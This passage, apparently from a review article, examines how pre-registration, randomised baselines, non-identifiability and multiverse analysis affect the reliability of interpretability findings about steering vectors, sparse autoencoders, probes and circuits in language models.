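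The finding in the title, *Readable Is Not Steerable*, comes from exploratory experiments. Modgil took 21 existing networks and pushed the internal state of each along its four main directions. None of the 84 directions changed the redrawn flow enough to pass the threshold. Modgil also fitted a direction to read the flow's spectral shape (how its energy is divided between large and small swirls). The readings correlated with the true shape at 0.97 to 0.99, but pushing along the direction changed almost nothing.

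Modgil then designed a network to be steerable. Information about the overall strength of the flow could reach the decoder only through a code of eight numbers, while a second route carried a degraded copy of the spectral shape. The registered question was whether fixed rules could find one direction in the code that controlled strength and another that controlled shape.

The strength direction worked in all five newly trained networks. The shape direction worked in three, but the pass mark was four, so the result was "partially supported". Three networks with an undamaged copy of the shape and three untrained networks had no working shape direction. This supports the idea behind the design, although the shape direction's success rate is very uncertain, with an interval from 15 to 95%.

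During exploration, the same design had worked in all three networks, which would happen about 22% of the time if its true success rate were 60%. A second rule for finding the shape direction also worked in three of the five new networks. Both rules worked in only one network, so someone free to choose the better rule for each network could have reported five successes out of five.

In the second study, Modgil tested whether a common training penalty makes enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid rotates, less prominent in the internal state. Modgil measured prominence as the correlation between enstrophy and the best of three slowly changing directions. The prediction required this correlation to fall by at least 0.20 in each of two types of network. In newly trained networks, it fell by 0.34 in one type but only 0.15 in the other, so the prediction failed. The networks from the exploration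 phase would have passed on the same test data, with a fall of 0.26.

New test data alone would not have revealed this problem, because the two sets of networks differed only in the random seeds used to train them. Each set had only three seeds, so chance could account for the difference in their results. A steering study that trains its own models or sparse autoencoders may need new training runs as well as new prompts.

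Modgil's first study tested whether learning to predict the flow makes a network organise its internal state around physical quantities. A simple classifier-like readout recovered three of five quantities clearly better from the trained network than from an untrained one. The plan also required those three to include the share of the area dominated by rotation, but recovery of that quantity barely improved. Without that requirement, the hypothesis would have been partially supported, but a network trained on made-up, non-physical dynamics would also have met this looser standard.

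### A prediction that came out in reverse

The other three studies measured activations without steering behaviour. Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, examined the directions found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

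Each coefficient f belongs to a feature with its own direction d. A feature is active on a text if its coefficient is above zero. The autoencoder used here, built for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, has about 16,000 features, and about 82 of them are active at a time. Researchers use these features because they are often easier to interpret than other directions in activation space, which tend to mix several meanings.

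Any two features define a plane. Richards moved the activation in a small circle within such a plane and tracked how the next layer transformed the plane's directions. These directions could end up slightly rotated after a full circle. The rotation per unit of area, called holonomy, indicates how much the space twists there. Richards predicted more twisting in planes with two active features than in planes with one active and one inactive feature, on the theory that twisting marks places where meaning is concentrated.

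The frozen design used 390 text passages and counted a difference as material if it reached 25%. The planes with two active features had 26% less holonomy (interval 14% to 36%). Six versions of the analysis all gave a decrease.

The registered verdict was "falsified", which is less informative than the data. Under the frozen rule, a prediction is falsified if its whole interval lies below a 25% increase, so a precise measurement of no effect would also have counted. A secondary prediction, that holonomy would rise with the size of the activation within the plane, was also falsified, with an interval from a 20% decrease to a 4% increase. A third prediction had no verdict because the random planes needed to test it were too different in size to compare fairly.

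The cause of the reversal is unknown. Richards picked the most strongly active pairs of features, so activation strength could matter more than meaning. In a later analysis, differences in how much the measuring procedure distorted the tracked directions accounted for about 40% of the variation in the result. The study did not test whether adding these features changes what Gemma writes, so it provides no evidence that they steer better or worse.

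### Conversational beliefs and unchosen paths

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied how models' answers and confidence change when a user pushes back. Tran measured confidence partly with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations at the model's first answer to predict whether that answer was right. Tran then froze the probe and applied it to later answers.

Before generating any data, Tran registered a pilot with two hypotheses, and both failed. The first was that after a misleading message from the user, the probe would predict correctness better than the model's stated confidence. The probe's advantage was only 0.06, with an interval that included zero. The second was that stated confidence would rise after such a message while the probe's estimate would not, but stated confidence fell by 0.17. Tran had also specified in the plan that the study would continue "with no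 surviving hypothesis" in this case.

Tran then noticed that models usually corrected a mistake when the user gave them the right answer, but almost never when the user only asked again. Two registered replications tested this on questions that a model had already got wrong twice. The pattern would fail for a model if any message that didn't contain an answer corrected at least 15% of its errors.

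None of these messages reached 15% on any of the four models. Supplying the right answer repaired 71 to 94% under the registered scoring, which checked whether the reply contained the answer's text. The true figures for Mistral-7B are probably lower, because its replies sometimes repeated the user's answer and then rejected it.

An observed rate below 15% does not rule out a true rate above it, and some of the intervals reached as high as 26%. Tran later ran a larger, unregistered test with about 300 errors per model. It excluded 15% for every message except the one that invited an answer without supplying it.

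The verdict for Llama-3-8B also depended on the scoring. When language models helped judge the replies, that same message repaired 24 of 160 errors, or 15%, the rate at which the pattern would fail. But by the same judgements, 9 of those 24 original answers had been right. Tran then removed every question that was not a repeated error by these judgements, which left 15 repairs out of 149 errors, or 10%.

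An exploratory finding about the probe was less robust. In all 24 combinations of model and dataset, the probe's score rose on answers that stayed wrong, which suggested that it followed the answer a model kept rather than the truth. But Tran had trained the probe on the same questions. In a later check that kept the test questions out of training, the rise held up on only two of six models.

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used a probe to look for information about options a model does not take. Gemma-4-31B read the rules of a small maze-like graph and chose action A or B. Sion tested whether the probe could use the activations just before the answer to identify, from six candidates, the second state on the path the model did not choose. Sion scored graphs in pairs that differed in the unchosen path, and counted a pair as correct only if the probe was right on both graphs. Guessing independently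 on each graph would succeed on about 2.8% of pairs.

The first target was unusable because, in all 300 pilot graphs, the state the probe was supposed to find was the one with the lowest reward printed in the prompt. The probe could have succeeded just by reading the printed rewards. Sion replaced the target before recording any activations for the probe.

Sion then tried 136 combinations of layer and probe settings on development data. The best scored 3.0%, about the same as guessing, while a simple comparison method that used only the text and the model's choice scored 15.6%. Sion froze the probe anyway and opened the sealed test set once. On 293 pairs, the probe scored 2.0% and the comparison method 19.5%. The registration required the probe to beat this method and three others.

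The registered failure rules out a claim of success for this probe, but it does not show that Gemma lacks information about the path it rejected. In exploratory checks, Sion found that the way the probe represented the candidates made it hard to recover even some labels printed in the prompt. A later experiment with a better representation scored 52.1%, which was not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing.

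### Clear failures and close calls

| Study | Intervention | Registered predictions that failed | Registered results that stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Steering | Four on Gemma, one on Mistral, one on Qwen | Many errors flip on Mistral and few on Phi |
| Modgil | Steering in the third study only | Main hypothesis of the first study, part of the second, and the full pass mark of the third | Networks that redraw the flow make enstrophy prominent |
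| Richards | No behavioural steering | More holonomy between active features | None |
| Tran | None | Both pilot hypotheses | Asking again rarely repairs an error |
| Sion | None | The probe beats simpler methods | None |

Registration probably did not change the measured results for Richards and Sion, whose predictions were too far off for a small change in the analysis to make them hold. But without registration, Richards could have presented the reversal as the original hypothesis, and Sion could have kept changing the probe until something worked. Similarly, the failure of Pinto's predictor of dose shifts was clear only because the prediction came before the measurement.

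In the closer cases, the verdict depended on the frozen rule. Modgil could have reported more success by using the exploration networks or by choosing a different rule for each network. A frozen rule is not always stricter, though. The replication on Llama succeeded under Tran's registered scoring but would have failed under the alternative judgements.

Most of the positive results that stood passed their thresholds comfortably. Mistral's flip rate on determinants was nearly three times the required 20%. The two types of network that redraw the flow scored 0.86 and 0.80 for the prominence of enstrophy, above the 0.70 Modgil had required. Because the thresholds were frozen, these results are harder to dismiss as the product of a convenient cut-off, although each still applies only to the models, tasks and doses tested.

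Most of these studies are recent preprints, and four of the five have a single author. Most of the registrations are in repositories that the researchers control, so outsiders depend at least partly on their account of the timing. The five are not a random sample of registered work, so the number of failures in the table cannot be used to estimate how often registered predictions fail. Researchers can abandon a registered study without publishing it, and those who choose to register may be more careful in other ways.

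None of the five studies was run both with and without registration, so they can't show how much registration reduced inflated claims. Modgil came closest by testing the networks used for exploration and new networks on the same sealed data, but both tests were part of a registered study.

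## Errors that freezing the settings does not remove

A team can register a bad analysis. If the judge model miscounts or the metric measures the wrong thing, the team can follow its plan exactly, repeat the test on new prompts and get the same wrong answer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of voxels tested, it found voxels that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The paper argues that interpretability has similar problems and separates four kinds of error.

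| Error | Meaning | Example from steering |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result is off because of limited data, random seeds or an uncorrected search | The best of 160 noisy settings |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | The model has no single direction for the behaviour |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Different vectors change the behaviour in the same way |
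| Mismatch with the claim | The measured quantity is not the one the claim is about | A score for detecting injected thoughts rises because the model favours "YES" |

Freezing the layer and dose removes selection bias, which is one part of the first error, but the held-out score can still be off by chance. A frozen test can also expose a misspecified explanation, since a poor fit often shows up on new prompts. It does little about the other two errors. For example, Hahami and colleagues' detection score came from a general shift towards "YES", which would probably have recurred on new prompts, so a registered test would probably have confirmed the score without revealing the mistake.

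### Sentiment in an untrained network

The demonstration in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses BERT with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. At each layer, they computed the principal components, the directions along which these averages vary most, and correlated each sentence's position along each component with whether its review was positive or negative. Some combinations of layer and component passed the usual 5% significance test, although the network had learned nothing.

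With 300 sentences, a correlation of only 0.11 is enough to pass a 5% significance test. A search over 12 layers with 20 components each would produce about 12 such correlations by chance, and correcting for all 240 comparisons would raise the threshold to about 0.21. The researchers left out any correction to show what an uncorrected search returns, and they expect that these weak correlations would not survive one.

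They also trained a probe on each layer's activations, and it predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. A random network still gives different words different activations, so the average activation probably contains information about which words are in the sentence, and a probe can learn which patterns go with "awful" and which with "wonderful". If so, the probe's accuracy is real and would hold up in a registered test on new reviews, but it is not evidence that the network computes sentiment.

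### Randomised networks as a comparison

Guessing is therefore too weak a baseline for a probe. A stricter baseline is the same analysis run on many copies of the network, each with random weights. The p-value is calculated as in the test of the maximum over a grid, but with these copies in place of random directions.

The sentiment version of this test used 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly outperformed those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is available from the words themselves before any layer has processed them.

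A registration needs to name which parts of the model a randomised control will randomise, because that choice determines what the control tests. One test on geography used Pythia-160m, a small open model, with its layers randomised but its trained word vectors kept. A probe on the word vectors of place names accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and a probe after the random layers accounted for about 38%. By the end of the model, the trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, so they do add geographical information. Keeping the word vectors tests what the later layers contribute, whereas randomising everything would have tested whether training matters at all.

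Comparisons with an untrained model are useful for testing claims about what activations contain. They are less useful for steering, because an untrained model writes gibberish with or without the steering vector. A matched random direction in the trained model is usually a more informative comparison for steering.

Researchers can also randomise the interpretability tool and leave the model unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. These scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.73 on causal editing, which tests whether changing features produces precise changes in the model, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained ones. An autoencoder could therefore pass a pre-registered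 threshold on either score without having learned meaningful directions.

### Different explanations of the same behaviour

An example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why more data may not settle which explanation is right. A system receives an input of 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. An explanation that uses only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that uses only B. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

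A different experiment can distinguish the explanations. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the explanation based on B alone. The same test on B rules out the explanation based on A alone. In a large model, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations, and a frozen plan includes only those the researchers thought of.

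Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the corresponding argument for steering. Adding a vector v at a small dose α changes the logits by approximately αJv, where the matrix J gives the rate at which each logit changes with each number in the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other direction v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the output. J varies from prompt to prompt, so the two vectors are fully equivalent only if Jv₀ = 0 on every prompt.

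One study built steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. It added random directions at right angles to each vector and used classifiers to score the steered text. The average difference in scores was about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and the study treated differences below 0.2 as negligible.

The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. The added directions had length 1, so if the original vectors were much longer, adding them barely changed where the vectors pointed. When Venkatesh and Kurapath made the added direction as long as the vector, it shifted Qwen's logits for formality by 41 units, nearly as much as the 44 units from steering itself. In a test across different kinds of prompt, some differences in truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these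 to the classifiers' higher variance, but higher variance would shrink a difference measured in standard deviations. The experiments show that classifier scores can miss differences between vectors, but they don't show that the vectors are equivalent.

This ambiguity matters less to an engineer than to someone who claims to have found the model's direction for politeness. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests that steering may require finding only the right group of directions, whereas editing a piece of knowledge requires finding the individual elements.

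### Circuits that change with the data and the method

Researchers have measured this kind of ambiguity more thoroughly for circuits than for steering vectors. A circuit is a set of connections inside a model that is supposed to produce a certain behaviour. To find one, researchers replace the signal each connection carries with the signal from an altered prompt, and score the connection by how much the output changes. They average the scores over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections.

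In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how stable the results are in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often about half its average. With a faster approximation that many studies use, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

They then resampled the prompts 100 times, found a circuit each time and compared the circuits in pairs. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Overlap averaged 0.56 across models and tasks. It averaged 0.79 with new datasets of the same kind and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts, although the average for paraphrased prompts leaves out one of the three tasks.

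Changing the method could have a much larger effect. In one task, a Llama model had to complete a date with a later year than the one in the prompt. One variant of the method found a circuit whose overlap with the reference circuit was only 0.086, or 3 shared connections out of 35. The two circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, so there was no good reason to prefer either on accuracy. Overlap was even lower in another task, at 0.071, but this is weaker evidence because all the circuits there disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

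Some of this instability is noise, which more data would reduce, and Méloux and colleagues do not claim that all of it is non-identifiability. Parts A and B in the small example, however, would stay indistinguishable even with unlimited data of the same kind. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the overlap across at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable.

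Circuits that share few connections can still work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the other groups. In every model except the smallest, a core shared across most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

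Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to switch between two rules depending on a cue, and the tests found that the circuits for the two rules worked differently. Low overlap between circuits is therefore weak evidence that the mechanisms differ.

### One behaviour under thousands of analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked how much a written conclusion about a model depends on the analyst's choices. The motivation was the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A circuit would be poor documentation if a second competent analyst found something else.

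The study covers one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, which is to work out who receives something in a short story. After "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to", for example, the answer is "Anna". Mahale varied seven choices:

- how to score connections
- what to put in place of a removed connection
- how to alter the prompts
- which metric to use for judging the circuit
- where to set the threshold for its size
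- which version of the prompts to use
- which random sample of prompts to draw

All the options came from published software. Mahale registered the full grid, but one of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold rule. In the other 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread.

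| Pairs of analyses compared | Share with different statements |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Mahale had registered 20% as the threshold for instability, so even the last comparison exceeds it. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common, from 28%, attributed it to late layers.

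Real analysts do not choose settings at random from a grid, so the 73.2% is not the chance that two of them would disagree. One metric accounts for 52% of the surviving circuits, although it made up only a quarter of the design. The smallest circuits, with 10 connections, are a third of the total and got only about 51% of the examples right. For a choice between two names, that would be close to guessing, so some of the disagreement is between circuits that a careful analyst would reject.

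However, discarding the small circuits might not make the analyses agree. The 27.1% average includes circuits of 5,000 or more connections, which all led to the same statement. Mahale's figures for each size imply that about 45% of same-size pairs disagreed among circuits of up to 2,000 connections, and the rate reached 57% at 2,000.

### Reproducible results from one arbitrary choice

Suppose one team registers a metric that selects the early layers and another registers one that selects the late layers. Both teams follow their plans, and each reproduces its own result on new prompts, but their conclusions contradict each other. Confidence intervals would not reveal the problem, because they normally account only for variation across prompts and not for the choice of metric.

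The same can happen with steering. Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector worked much better when they steered every token than when they steered only the response. If one team registered the first option and another team registered the second, both could replicate their own results and still disagree about how well the vector works.

A multiverse analysis shows how a result depends on analysis choices by running many reasonable combinations of them and reporting all the results. *IPMAN* (2026), which presents a way to display such analyses, describes the original example. A 2013 study reported that the link between women's fertility and their voting preferences depended on whether they were in a relationship. In 2016, Steegen and colleagues reanalysed the data using 210 combinations of rules for defining fertility, defining relationship status and excluding participants. The result was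 significant under only some of the combinations.

The hypothetical team with the vector for correcting false claims could do this with little extra work, because it already has the responses. Two judge models, two sets of judging instructions and two rules for unreadable verdicts give eight analyses. If the measured rise stays between 7 and 10 points across all eight, these choices hardly matter, but if it ranges from −1 to 12, the registered rise of 9 points depends heavily on them. Trying a second way of computing the vector would double the number of analyses and require new steered responses.

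The analyses must all estimate the same quantity, a condition that *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) calls essential. Two judges scoring the same responses meet this condition. The vector may do different things at doses of 2% and 6%, so those doses do not meet it and belong on a dose-response curve. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that adding poorly justified options can also hide a real effect.

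All eight analyses in the multiverse use the same responses, so eight positive results are much weaker evidence than eight independent confirmations. Mahale computed no p-values across the grid for this reason. The analyses can also share a mistake. If every judge counts any contradiction of the user as a correction, all eight will overstate the effect.

### New models and new prompt sets

Replication shows whether a result extends beyond the original sample. New prompts of the same kind test whether the result depended on the chance selection of the first set, and prompts on other topics or in other formats test how general the effect is. New models test whether the finding holds beyond the model first studied. Most circuit studies examine a single model, and often a single saved stage of its training, according to *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop. *Understanding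 AI from the Inside* (2026) describes repeating an analysis at neighbouring stages of training and with other random seeds. Such repetition can change the conclusion, as in Modgil's second study, where a prediction failed on newly trained networks but would have passed on the earlier ones.

As of August 2026, Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160m, including the criteria for success and failure, but had not run it. If the replication also gives a high flip rate, the instability is not limited to GPT-2 small, though it could still be limited to the task.

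A replication that copies every choice in the original experiment also repeats any mismatch between the measurement and the claim. A steering vector that makes "YES" more likely in one model may well do the same in ten, which would raise the detection score in all of them. Only a different measurement, such as the unrelated questions that Hahami and colleagues asked, would expose the problem.

### What the date of a choice can show

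Defenders of registration can reply that it at least shows which analysis the researchers chose before they saw the result. This helps substantially when reasonable analyses disagree as much as they do in Mahale's grid, because a researcher who favoured late layers and was free to try many analyses could almost certainly find a defensible one that points to them.

Researchers who register a metric in advance may still have chosen it because of the results they expected. Someone who has read similar studies or run a pilot may know which metric tends to favour late layers, and can register that metric in good or bad faith. When two teams register different metrics and reach opposite conclusions, the registration dates give no reason to believe one team over the other. The teams would have to argue about which metric fits the claim, or run both.

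A plan can also omit choices that matter. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Breznau and colleagues in which many teams analysed the same data. The choices the organisers could identify explained 2.6% of the variance in the results, and 95.2% remained unexplained. Steering researchers have an advantage because they can register code that fixes every step. Others can then change one line at a time to test how each choice affects the result, but those effects remain unknown until someone runs the tests.

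Mahale's registered comparison shows how a planned analysis can mislead. It pooled circuits of all sizes, which made the discovered circuits look less consistent than random ones, with flip rates of 73.2% for discovered circuits and 67.7% for random ones. This happened because random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touch every component of the model, so they all produce the same statement. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size, the order reversed, with flip rates of 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. Registration ensured that the paper reported the pooled figures, but readers needed the breakdown by size to interpret them.
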